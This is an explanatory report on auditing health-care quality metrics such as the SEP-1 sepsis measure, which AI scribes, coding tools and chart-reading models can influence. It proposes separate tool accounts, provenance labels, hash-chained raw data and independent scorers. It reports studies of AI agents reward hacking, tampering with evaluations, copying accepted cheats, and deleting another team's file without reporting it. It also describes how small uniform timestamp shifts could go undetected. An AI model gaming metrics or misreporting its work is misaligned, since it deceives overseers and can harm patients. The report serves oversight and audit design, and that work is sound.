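# Independent audits of health-care metrics that AI systems can influence

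## How a health system's AI can change the numbers that judge it

A health-care quality metric is a number meant to show how well a hospital, clinic or ambulance service looks after its patients, such as the rate of infections after surgery or the hours people wait in an emergency department. Governments and insurers use these metrics to rank providers, to pay them and sometimes to decide which managers keep their jobs. Much of the data comes from the providers themselves. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) trace the worry that people might manipulate such data back to Florence Nightingale, who published hospital death rates in the nineteenth century.

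Health systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes, suggest billing codes, prompt treatment and read records for quality reporting. Software that a hospital bought partly to raise its scores can therefore change the data used to calculate them. An independent audit measures the same care in a way that the software cannot affect.

### One metric, from the bedside to the published score

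Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and delayed treatment can kill. In the United States, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, publishes SEP-1, the share of patients with severe sepsis or septic shock who received a set of steps on time. For instance, staff should measure lactate in the blood, take blood cultures and give antibiotics within three hours of onset. A case passes only if staff completed every step that applied to the patient. SEP-1 is a *reported metric*, meaning a figure that a health system publishes or that affects what it earns.

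A health system's score depends first on the care it gives, and AI can change that care. When a feverish, confused patient comes into the emergency department, a nurse takes her pulse and blood pressure. A prediction model may use those readings to compute her sepsis risk and send an alert, perhaps with a list of preset orders. If the alert gets her antibiotics an hour earlier, she benefits and the score improves, as it is meant to when care improves.

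An ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to the consultation, may now write the first draft of the note. Its wording can affect the three-hour clock, which depends on when the record first shows a suspected infection together with signs of inflammation and organ trouble. A draft that puts the suspicion at 2.10 pm instead of 1.20 pm can give the hospital fifty more minutes.

After discharge, coders turn the patient's record into diagnosis codes, often with software that suggests them. The codes affect what the hospital can bill, so a tool that finds more diagnoses, or more severe ones, can raise the hospital's income. They also determine whether the case is included in the sepsis measure.

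The next step is chart abstraction, in which a trained reader, often a nurse, goes through the record and answers the questions needed to score the measure, such as when the infection first appeared and when the antibiotics started. Language models can read the same record and propose the answers. A hospital can also run such a model before it submits anything and send the apparent failures back for a second reading. This is partly quality control, but rereading only the failures corrects cases that the first reader wrongly failed and misses those wrongly passed.

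The score is passing cases divided by eligible cases. Suppose a hospital has 200 eligible cases in a year and passes 120 of them, or 60%. It can reach 70% by treating 20 more patients in time, which makes 140 of 200. It can also reach 70% without helping any patient, either by shifting the recorded start time in 20 late cases (140 of 200) or by coding 29 of the failures as something other than sepsis (120 of 171).

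Some changes to the paperwork are honest and make the record more accurate. The old start time may have been wrong, or a scribe may capture a remark the doctor forgot to type. *Gaming* means improving a reported metric without improving the care it stands for, or while harming that care, whether or not anyone intends it. It can be hard to separate from other side effects of measurement. *Identifying unintended consequences of quality indicators* (Lester, Hannon and Campbell, 2011) reports on focus groups with British family doctors and identifies the potential for gaming, along with fixation on whatever the measure covers, loss of the patient's wider context, and misreading of the numbers. An auditor who compares the score with the care can find that they no longer match without first determining which of these problems is the cause.

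The *optimised system* is the set of AI tools that someone has tuned or selected to improve a reported metric, together with the staff and vendors who run them. It includes the people because a doctor who accepts a suggested phrase with one click helps that phrase reach the score. An *audit channel* is a way of measuring the same care that does not pass through the optimised system. In the sepsis example, a researcher who stands in the emergency department and times the antibiotics is an audit channel, but a second AI tool that reads the scribe's note is not, however good it is, because it starts from the same text.

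### Four situations behind one good score

The theory of the problem predates these tools. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied the "star ratings" that the government began publishing in 2001 for trusts, the organisations that make up England's National Health Service. Each trust received zero to three stars, based mostly on a few key targets. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs as a result.

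Ambulance trusts joined the system in 2002. Their main target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Three trusts met the target in the year to March 2001, and 26 of 31 met it four years later.

Bevan and Hood argued that an official can learn little from a report that a trust has met its target, unless the official already knows what sort of people run the trust. Four different situations produce the same report.

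1. All is well. Ambulances arrive sooner and nothing else has got worse.
2. The measured part of the service has improved at the expense of an unmeasured part. Critics alleged that some trusts moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where more calls lie within eight minutes' drive, and left rural patients to wait longer.
3. The trust has hit the target and missed the point. The rules for category A were odd enough that some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that happened to carry the label.
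4. The trust has missed the target and concealed it, by exploiting loose definitions or by inventing data.

Sepsis scores can improve in the same four ways. Septic patients may simply get antibiotics sooner. They may also get them sooner because nurses are neglecting other patients, or because the hospital now gives antibiotics to everyone with a fever. Or the antibiotics may come no sooner, and only the recorded start times have changed.

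There is good evidence of concealment in ambulance response times. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found during a review that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then reanalysed the data for the whole of England. Without interference, the number of calls falls gradually and unevenly as response times lengthen, with no break at eight minutes. The inspectors found signs of correction in about a third of trusts, and the plainest case had a tall spike at eight minutes. To test such breaks, they fitted a line to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of the trusts with a marked break, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval.

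One trust's recorded times spiked at every whole minute because its staff rounded manual entries to the nearest minute. This was bad record-keeping but not gaming, and a less careful analyst could easily have accused them of manipulating the figures.

The inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Judging by the recorded times, then, most of the gain was probably real. Bevan and Hamblin also report that Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same eight-minute standard without the public ranking and reached fewer than 60% of such calls in time. This comparison makes it hard to conclude that England should simply have dropped the target.

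A spike test also detects only the crudest way to change the numbers. Trusts logged anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as category A, and they differed over when the clock started. Neither practice produces a spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin found these problems of definition more troubling than the corrected times. AI documentation tools work on the kind of wording that determines which category a case belongs to and when it began.

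### The audit hole

Bevan and Hood criticised the government more sharply than the ambulance crews, because nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings, although much of it came from the organisations being assessed. They called this the "audit hole". Evidence of gaming turned up by chance, through particular inquiries, anecdotes, or patient surveys that contradicted the official emergency waiting times. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. From the studies they reviewed, Bevan and Hood estimated that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed, a range that is wide partly because so few people had checked.

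Bevan and Hood suggest that a government may leave such a gap open because it suits the people at the top, who also want the reported figures to improve. They point to the Soviet Union, where the bodies that supervised factories had an interest in the same success indicators as the factories, and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Something similar could happen in a hospital. The quality department, the chief executive and the software vendor all benefit when the sepsis score goes up, and none has much reason to pay for a check that might lower it.

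Misreporting in the ambulance service also continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. A separate audit of the Wiltshire service found that control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since then.

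### What AI changes

Bevan and Hood explained gaming by motive and opportunity. They sorted providers into four types, two of which do not game: "saints", who report their own failures, and "honest triers", who neither volunteer bad news nor manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" share the system's aims but will game it given a reason and a chance. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and hide what they do.

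That reassurance is weaker when AI is involved, because an optimiser can find a loophole that nobody was looking for. A hospital with honest staff might try three AI scribes and keep the one with the best sepsis score. If that scribe scores best because it tends to record infections later, the hospital has selected for gaming even though nobody acted dishonestly. Training can have the same result. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding results. NIST, the US standards agency, says that unless developers design the tasks carefully, the model can settle on an unintended solution that still earns a high reward, a problem it calls "reward hacking".

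The output does not always look like misconduct, either. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools), 72% of the cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, which suggests that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A reviewer who reads only the explanation may well find it sensible. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tests a situation even closer to a hospital's. Its agents must improve a machine-learning model and are judged by a single number, which they can raise by tampering with the evaluation instead of improving the model.

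The Wiltshire staff altered their calls by hand over sixteen months, while a change to a scribe's template affects every note from the day the hospital installs it. Such a change may also be harder to detect, since a tool that shifts all start times slightly produces no spike at the threshold and no contrast between honest and dishonest clerks. The best clue in the data might be a jump in the score on the date of the update, but a real improvement in care would look the same.

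Optimisers can also adapt when someone closes a loophole. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that AI models told not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks cheated less often, but that the remaining cheating shifted towards other routes. Cheating can also spread among agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Nobody has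 tested whether hospital agents behave like this. If they do, catching a bad entry would not be enough while other agents could still read it.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The margins of error are wide. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

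Gray Swan presents these as ordinary tasks, not health tasks, and neither 0.8% nor 62.8% is an estimate of how often a scribe or a coding tool would game a quality measure. The spread between models is still a problem for hospitals, which often buy a product without choosing the model inside it. A vendor that swaps models in a routine update could change how the product behaves when given a target, and the hospital might notice only that its score improved.

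## Tracing who can write to each number

Before a hospital builds an audit channel, it needs to list every piece of data behind a metric, and every person and program that can change each piece, so that it knows what the channel must avoid. *Write access* means the ability to create, change, delete or select those data, either directly or through a person who accepts a suggestion. A list of software permissions will miss indirect write access.

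The natural place to start is the measure's specification. For SEP-1, the record-software company Epic publishes the layout of the database table that holds a hospital's answers for each case. The table, *CMS SEP1 ABSTN*, includes fifteen clinical dates and times, from the first evidence of organ trouble to the repeat lactate test. Someone then has to trace each value in a handful of recent cases back to the keystroke, device or model that produced it.

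### Five routes

A contractor for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, answers hospitals' questions about SEP-1 in public webinars. The answers in CMS's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025) show that a small entry can decide a case.

The most direct route is *writing the data*. Patients with septic shock or low blood pressure should normally get 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2,400 mL for someone who weighs 80 kg. In one of the webinar's examples, such a patient received 1,500 mL. A comment on the order for the first litre limited the volume because of chronic kidney disease, which lowered the target to 1,000 mL. Without the comment, 1,500 mL would have fallen short of the 2,400 mL target, so software that drafts order comments can turn a fail into a pass.

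A program that doesn't write to the record can still influence it by prompting a clinician who does. A pop-up question about whether there is a reason to give less fluid may remind a doctor of a real reason or give her a convenient excuse. In both cases, the entry appears under her name.

A third route is *choosing which patients enter the denominator*. In another example from the webinar, a doctor wrote that she suspected COVID-19, and the laboratory test came back negative. The case still left the measure because no clinician's note within six hours ruled the disease out. In a nearly identical case, a doctor's note included the negative result, so the earlier suspicion no longer counted and the case stayed in the measure. A note template that copies laboratory results could therefore decide who is in the measure. These were the 2025 rules. CMS's *Release of Specifications Manual for National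 Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025) announces the removal of a COVID-19 exclusion, so this gap may have closed. An inventory needs redoing whenever the manual changes.

The denominator can also grow because a tool finds more sepsis. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* describes a Swiss hospital where sepsis coding rose in wards that used an AI system and stayed flat in control wards. Either better recognition or a lower threshold for coding sepsis would produce that pattern. Deaths among patients the algorithm flagged also fell in the AI wards but not in the control wards, which is some evidence for better recognition.

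The fourth route is *shifting timestamps*. One hospital asked about a triage nurse who recorded at 4.00 pm that the family suspected a urinary infection, while the doctor first mentioned infection at 5.53 pm. The nurse's note counts. If the patient already showed inflammation and organ trouble at 4.00 pm, the clock starts 113 minutes earlier than the doctor's note would suggest. A triage tool that omits the family's remark would therefore give the hospital 113 more minutes to meet the treatment deadline. The start time can also determine whether a case is counted at all. Under the rules that CMS (2021) explained, a case failed if antibiotics came more than three hours after severe sepsis began, and was excluded if they came more than 24 hours before.

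The last route is *scoring the case*. The hospital or its vendor reads the chart and submits the answers, which it can usually change or delete for about four and a half months, until the quarterly deadline. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026), SEP-1 is the only measure in that programme that still depends on this kind of chart reading.

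### SEP-1, element by element

The SEP-1 flowchart has 63 steps and ends in a pass, a fail or exclusion from the measure. The treatments that follow the three-hour steps include drugs to raise blood pressure and a second check of the patient's circulation. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0500* gives a six-hour window for these later treatments.

The table groups the 63 steps by the data they use. It assumes a hospital with a sepsis alert, an ambient scribe, a coding tool and a language model that reads charts. Because the model can misread any entry, the scoring route applies to every row, so the table lists it only at the end.

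| Data element | Where the entry comes from | What an AI tool could change | Other open routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis diagnosis code | Coder's reading of the record | Suggest a sepsis code or leave it out | Writing, prompting, denominator |
| Transfer from another hospital | Arrival notes | Describe the arrival as a transfer, which removes the case | Writing, denominator |
| Palliative care, refused treatment, enrolment in a sepsis trial | Orders and notes | Draft or prompt wording that removes the case | Writing, prompting, denominator |
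| Suspected infection | First note by a nurse or doctor | Omit an early remark or record it later | Writing, prompting, timestamps, denominator |
| Inflammation and organ trouble | Vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator records | Attribute an abnormal reading to a chronic illness, so that it no longer counts | Writing, prompting, timestamps, denominator |
| Start of severe sepsis | The infection, inflammation and organ entries together | Any change to those entries carries over | Timestamps |
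| Septic shock and its start | Lactate, blood pressure or a doctor's note | Add or omit the diagnosis; pick among laboratory times | Writing, prompting, timestamps |
| First and repeat lactate | Laboratory system | Prompt the test | Prompting, timestamps |
| Blood cultures | Collection time; any accepted reason for delay | Prompt the test; draft the reason | Writing, prompting, timestamps |
| Antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs | Medication record | Prompt an earlier dose; alter a time typed by hand | Prompting, timestamps |
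| Fluids | Order, comment and volume given | Draft a reason for a smaller target | Writing, prompting, timestamps |
| Reassessment of circulation | Clinician's note that it took place | Draft the sentence | Writing, prompting, timestamps |
| Pass, fail or out of the measure | Answers to all of the above | Propose the answers; reopen the fails | Scoring |

Good tools also prompt clinicians, so an open route does not imply wrongdoing. The rows that deserve the most suspicion are those where the only evidence is a sentence in the chart, such as the reassessment, because a chart reader can confirm that the sentence is there but not that anyone examined the patient.

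One weak row matters a good deal because a patient passes SEP-1 only if every required step is completed. If patients need seven steps and staff complete each one 95% of the time, independently, about 70% of patients pass (0.95 to the seventh power). Making a single step look perfect raises the pass rate to nearly 74%.

### A hypothetical hospital group

Later calculations use a hypothetical hospital group with 4,000 SEP-1 cases a year. The group installs an AI tool that drafts notes, prompts doctors and scores every case. In the following year, reported compliance rises from 62% to 90%, which increases the number of passes by 1,120, from 2,480 to 3,600.

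These figures would move the group from the middle of the national rankings to the top. For payments based on care in 2025, CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) sets an achievement threshold of 61.8% and a benchmark of 86.1%. MHA's *Medicare Quality Programs Reference Guide* (2026), from a state hospital association, defines the threshold as the median hospital's score in an earlier period and the benchmark as the average of the best tenth.

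With all five routes open, the 90% alone cannot show how many of the 1,120 extra passes reflect better care.

### A language model that scores sepsis care

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego have tested a language model as a SEP-1 scorer, first on old charts and then in live use.

*Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot, which ran a small open model on the records of 100 cases that the hospital had already reported to CMS in early 2022. The model's result matched the manual one in 90 cases. A senior sepsis physician reviewed the other ten and agreed with the model in four. The model's mistakes included treating palliative radiation therapy as a decision to give comfort care only, which can wrongly exclude a patient from the measure.

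The pilot is dated, since current models are far stronger than the one it used, but it is still useful for showing how unreliable the human standard was. Boussina and colleagues cite earlier work in which three reviewers agreed on the start time of sepsis in only 36% of cases. The pilot's 90% agreement with manual abstraction is therefore a respectable result, but measured against an inconsistent standard.

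The later study, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026), used the scorer to give doctors feedback. It randomised 66 emergency physicians at two hospitals, 33 to each arm, between December 2024 and July 2025. In the intervention arm, the model scored each sepsis case when the patient was discharged. The doctor then received an email with either congratulations or an explanation of what had gone wrong and how to improve the care or the documentation, sometimes followed by a phone call. Control doctors got feedback only if their case fell into the hospital's random sample of 20 a month, usually three or four months later.

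The analysis covered 301 patients, 180 in the intervention arm and 121 in the control arm. SEP-1 compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. The statistical model estimated a gain of 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Patient outcomes did not measurably improve. Within 30 days, 13.9% of intervention patients and 10.7% of control patients died, and about a fifth of each arm went to intensive care. The differences in deaths and intensive care admissions were not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to show much about whether the feedback raised or lowered deaths.

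Practically all of the improvement was in the fluid step, which a written reason can satisfy. Doctors failed that step in 16 control cases (13.2%) and 3 intervention cases (1.7%). Without the fluid failures, 19 of 117 scored control cases (16%) and 27 of 175 intervention cases (15%) failed.

The amount of fluid patients received differed less between the arms. Among those with a recorded volume, 74.0% in the intervention arm and 66.7% in the control arm got the full 30 mL per kilogram, a difference that chance could easily explain. In each arm, 19 patients got less than the full volume. These may not be the same patients who failed the step, but the most likely explanation is that intervention doctors more often wrote down why they had given less, a possibility Boussina and colleagues also raise. Where the reason was real, the record became more accurate and the hospital deserved to pass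 under the rules, though the patient's treatment may not have changed.

### Why the scorer should be separate

The model also made the first judgement of the trial's main outcome. Three members of the study team, all experienced SEP-1 reviewers, then checked every case in the measure, and their review determined the final score. One of them, Gabriel Wardi, directs the hospital's sepsis programme and made the phone calls to intervention doctors. The team revised the system during the trial as reviews revealed errors. Boussina and colleagues describe the randomisation as single-blind, but the registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2026), lists no masking.

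The problem is in the design, and it would remain even if everyone involved were scrupulous. None of this suggests that anyone skewed the scores. People reviewed every eligible case, which is more checking than most quality reporting gets, and the team published the fluid volumes that allow a sceptical reading.

A tool that both coaches doctors and grades their notes uses the same interpretation of the rules for both tasks. Suppose it wrongly accepts a vague phrase as a reason for giving less fluid. The intervention doctors learn that phrase from its emails, and the tool then passes their notes. Control doctors never learn the phrase, so the error inflates only the intervention arm's score. Reviewers can catch this, but they may lean towards the model's answer if they see it first. The final 92% agreement between the model and experts doesn't rule out the problem, because it is an average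 over both arms.

A separate scorer, who had not given the feedback, would read the charts without seeing the model's answers or knowing which doctors received feedback. Scoring 301 patients this way would take modest effort, and scoring a random subset would have taken even less. But this would remove only the influence that comes through scoring. A misleading note would still mislead the new scorer, which is why the measured fluid volumes are so useful.

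Keeping the two jobs together makes sense in daily work. UC San Diego Health (2026) stresses that fast scoring lets it guide staff while a case is still fresh. But it has also replaced the outside contractor that read its SEP-1 charts with an AI workflow that people review. The contractor was hardly independent, since hospital nurses and a physician reviewed its answers before submission, but it did read the charts without the model.

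Commercial interest is another reason to have an outside reader. Clairyon (2026) announced the trial as evidence for its own AI agent. For the pilot, UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2024) disclosed that Boussina co-founded and holds equity in Healcisio, a start-up whose award paid for part of the work.

The trial also gives the hypothetical group a comparison. A gain of 13 points would account for 520 of the group's 1,120 extra passes. The group's reported gain of 28 points is above the trial's confidence interval, but the group started from a lower base and had more room to improve. If its tool disagreed with experts in 8% of cases, and every disagreement favoured the group, scoring errors would account for 320 passes. The other 800 would have to come from care or from the other four routes.

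### Which metrics to audit first

No hospital can trace and audit every metric at once. The order should depend on what is at stake, how many of the five routes are open, and whether anyone outside the health system holds data on the same care. A workable rule is to multiply three numbers:

- stakes: 1 if the metric is only for internal use, 2 if it is public, 3 if it affects pay;
- open routes: 0 to 5;
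- outside data: 1 if they exist, 2 if they do not.

The weights are untested judgements. Multiplying has the advantage that a metric with no open route scores zero, however much money depends on it.

SEP-1 scores 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, the maximum. It is one of six measures in the safety category, which makes up a quarter of a hospital's total score in Medicare's value-based purchasing programme. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the programme withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money based on performance. Nobody outside the hospital routinely records when a nurse hung the antibiotics.

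Deaths within 30 days of a pneumonia admission also affect pay. The hospital's own codes influence which patients count and how ill they appear, so writing, prompting and the denominator are all open to influence, but Medicare has its own enrolment data. The score is 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. A survey of how well nurses communicated scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, because patients provide the answers and the main opportunity for influence is in how the hospital or its vendor handles the completed forms.

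The CMS directory (2026) lists the data source for each Medicare measure, which is enough for a first pass in an afternoon. The ranking needs review whenever a new tool creates another way to change a number, or when managers tie a bonus to a figure previously used only internally.

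## Keeping AI clinical tools from writing to the evaluation data

Ordinary computer security can prevent most direct changes to the data behind a metric. A hospital can stop a program from changing a laboratory time, reopening a submitted answer or deleting a case. It is much harder to stop a program from drafting a sentence that a tired doctor signs, and technical controls alone do not prevent it.

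### A separate account for each tool

The quickest way to install a new tool is to run it under an existing account or the login of the doctor who uses it, but the log then lists a person or a generic interface as the author of whatever the tool wrote. A hospital avoids this by giving each tool its own service account (a login for a program) and granting that account only the permissions the tool needs, a practice known as "least privilege".

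Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the standard for exchanging health data, makes read-only permissions practical. Programs that connect through its companion standard, SMART on FHIR, request access in small units called scopes. The scope `system/Observation.rs` lets a program acting on its own read (`r`) and search (`s`) Observation records, which hold vital signs and laboratory results. Adding `c`, `u` or `d` would let it create, update or delete them. A sepsis alert needs to read these records but not change them.

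The hypothetical group with 4,000 SEP-1 cases a year might divide permissions as follows.

| Account | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Vital signs, laboratory results | Alerts, in a table of its own |
| Ambient scribe | The current visit | Draft notes only |
| Coding tool | Signed notes, results | Suggested codes, in a queue for a coder |
| Copying program | Feeds from monitors, laboratory and pharmacy | New entries in the untouched copy |
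| Audit scorer | The untouched copy, the signed chart | Its own results, in a store closed to the other tools |

Scopes give fairly coarse control over access. An AI scribe with permission to create documents can create finished notes as well as drafts, so the server needs another rule that rejects everything except drafts from that account. A tool that starts inside a doctor's session may also receive a `user/` scope, which is based on the doctor's own permissions. The log then has to record the program as well as the doctor.

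NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* recommends two-way integration between the scribe and the patient record, partly because copying and pasting causes errors and can put a note in the wrong patient's record. But two-way integration also gives the tool ongoing permission to write to the record. A drafts area keeps most of the benefit, because the note arrives in the right chart and stays a draft until a clinician signs it.

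A product's name is a poor guide to the permissions it needs. According to ASPE, the US health department's policy office, some AI scribes also suggest diagnoses, medication orders and diagnosis codes. NHS England warns that generative products can gain new functions unintentionally, or because a user typed an instruction. Someone should therefore review a product's permissions at every update.

### Labels for AI-written text

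Auditors need labels that separate human-entered, AI-suggested and AI-drafted text. With these labels, an auditor who finds "fluids limited because of kidney disease" in a chart can tell whether the doctor typed it, picked it from a list of suggestions or left it in an AI draft.

HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, has written a trial labelling standard called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. It requires every record that AI has influenced to carry the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Hospitals can also choose to add a "Provenance" entry with the model's name and version, the prompt, the data the model received and the person who verified the result.

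An auditor can't tell from the compulsory code how much of a note AI wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it. A note that AI wrote in full gets the same code as a note in which AI changed one word. The ballot version of the standard had experimental HL7 codes that distinguished content reported by an AI from content that a clinician had reviewed and asserted, but HL7 later removed them. *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026), a code set from the developer cognovis, makes a similar distinction, with separate codes for "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "human-reviewed". It cites the transparency article of the EU's AI Act, but no hospital has to use it. A hospital that wants labels it can audit should require the Provenance entry in its contracts and label individual fields, which the HL7 standard permits.

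A more serious weakness is that the labels are voluntary. HL7 treats each one as a declaration by the system that produced the data, and the standard does not cover how to detect AI use. It also does not yet cover HL7's older message formats, so a label may be lost when data moves between systems.

Some AI text never passes through a system that could label it. The inspector general for the US veterans' health service, VA OIG (2026), found that clinicians there use general chat tools not designed specifically for clinical work. According to VA OIG, the service offers training but does not centrally curate or evaluate the prompts. If a doctor pastes a paragraph from such a tool into a chart, the text looks like her own typing. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, though a label is good evidence that it was.

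### An untouched copy of the raw data

To catch later changes, the hospital needs a copy of the data from before any AI tool could act on them. For sepsis, this means bedside monitor readings, laboratory collection and result times, barcode scans made when nurses gave drugs, infusion pump volumes, and the triage nurse's typed entries. The copy should be append-only, so that programs can add entries but nobody can alter or delete one until its retention period ends. A correction goes in as a new entry beside the old one.

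Suppose a triage nurse notes at 1.20 pm that a patient may have an infection, but the final chart puts the first suspicion at 2.10 pm. The copy still has the 1.20 entry, so the hospital has to explain the difference, though there may be a good reason for it.

A hash makes tampering with the copy visible. It is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. Each day the copying program can calculate

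h(t) = H( h(t−1) ‖ d(t) )

where d(t) is the day's data, h(t−1) is the previous day's hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Anyone who alters an entry from March changes every hash from that day onwards. An administrator who controls both the data and the hashes could recalculate the whole chain, so the hospital should send each day's hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The string is useless for reconstructing a day's records, so sending it costs almost nothing in privacy.

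Access logs also record who made each change and when, and they are most informative when many changes are examined together. Suppose the hypothetical group's first reading passes 3,200 of its 4,000 cases, and staff then reopen only the 800 failures and change 400 of them to passes, raising the score from 80% to 90%. Each edit might be defensible, but the log would show 400 changes from fail to pass and none from pass to fail. Rereading a random set of cases would rarely produce changes in only one direction, unless the first reader's only errors were failing cases that should have passed.

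A matching hash proves that an entry has not changed since the program stored it, but not that the entry was true when it arrived. Consultation notes also have no earlier text to copy, because the AI scribe writes the first version and the only raw data are the spoken words of the consultation.

### Another team, another model

The audit scorer should work from the untouched copy as well as the signed chart, and the people who run it should not report to the quality department or the vendor. NHS England likewise advises hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

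A second model helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first model's. Take 1,000 cases that truly fail SEP-1, and two models that each wrongly pass 8% of them. If the mistakes are unrelated, both models wrongly pass about 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08), or six cases. The remaining mistakes produce disagreements, which a person can settle. If the two models make identical mistakes, 80 cases get through without any disagreement. In general the share is

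p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 4.3%, or 43 cases, which is about seven times as many as independence would suggest. A hospital can estimate ρ only by having people read some of the cases on which the models agree. These are exactly the cases that a review of disagreements skips.

Two vendors may have built their products on the same model, so the contract should require each vendor to name its model and give notice before changing it. A shared vendor is a problem even when the models differ. Some hospitals buy a scribe from the company that already supplies their record software, and that company may then run the scribe, the chart and the access log. Hashes held outside the hospital matter most when one company runs all three.

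Auditors also have to keep their evaluation labels, the verdicts on individual cases, away from the tool, because a model that trains on them can learn the answers to the test. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark built from published clinical cases, suggests how much this can matter. GPT-5, now an old model, scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff and nearly 10 percentage points lower on later ones. Some of that drop may have come from newer medicine that wasn't in the model's training data, rather than from the model not having seen the answers.

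An auditor can check compliance with the ban by looking for test cases in the training data. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes counting the test notes that have a near-duplicate there, and reporting the count at every similarity threshold so that nobody can pick a flattering one. This requires access to the vendor's training data, which a hospital will have to negotiate before it signs the contract.

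The ban needs to cover more than model training. A developer who rewrites a prompt after reading the failed cases has fitted the tool to the labels, and so has a manager who keeps the AI scribe with the best audit score. The ban has a drawback, because case-by-case feedback improved SEP-1 compliance in the San Diego trial. The hospital can still give doctors feedback from the reported score, while the auditor releases only totals. The ban also doesn't prevent a vendor from tuning its product to SEP-1's published rules, which requires no labels.

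### When advice changes the outcome

A tool can also alter evaluation data without anyone editing the records, by changing what happens to patients. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without early treatment. Staff act on the alerts and prevent ten of those cases. The records then show 30 cases of shock. The ten prevented cases count as false alarms, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 30% instead of 40%.

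Advice can also make a wrong prediction look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital withholds ECMO when the predicted chance is below 10%, so the patient doesn't get it, and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for these patients, even if every entry in their charts is accurate.

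Research on these loops began with simulations. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used 31,269 intensive-care records to simulate self-fulfilling predictions. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the program changed the patient's label from survival to death. It then updated the model on the altered labels and repeated the process. In one experiment the false-alarm rate started at 20% and kept climbing, while AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed level. The researchers could detect the rise because they tested each version on patients whose labels the model could not affect. The effect was considerably smaller when the simulated doctors were more sceptical of the model.

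In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data from 130,000 patients to simulate the opposite case, in which correct warnings save patients. In one experiment, 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. The team tried recording which patients had received care because of a prediction, and tried dropping those patients from the data, but neither method restored the lost specificity.

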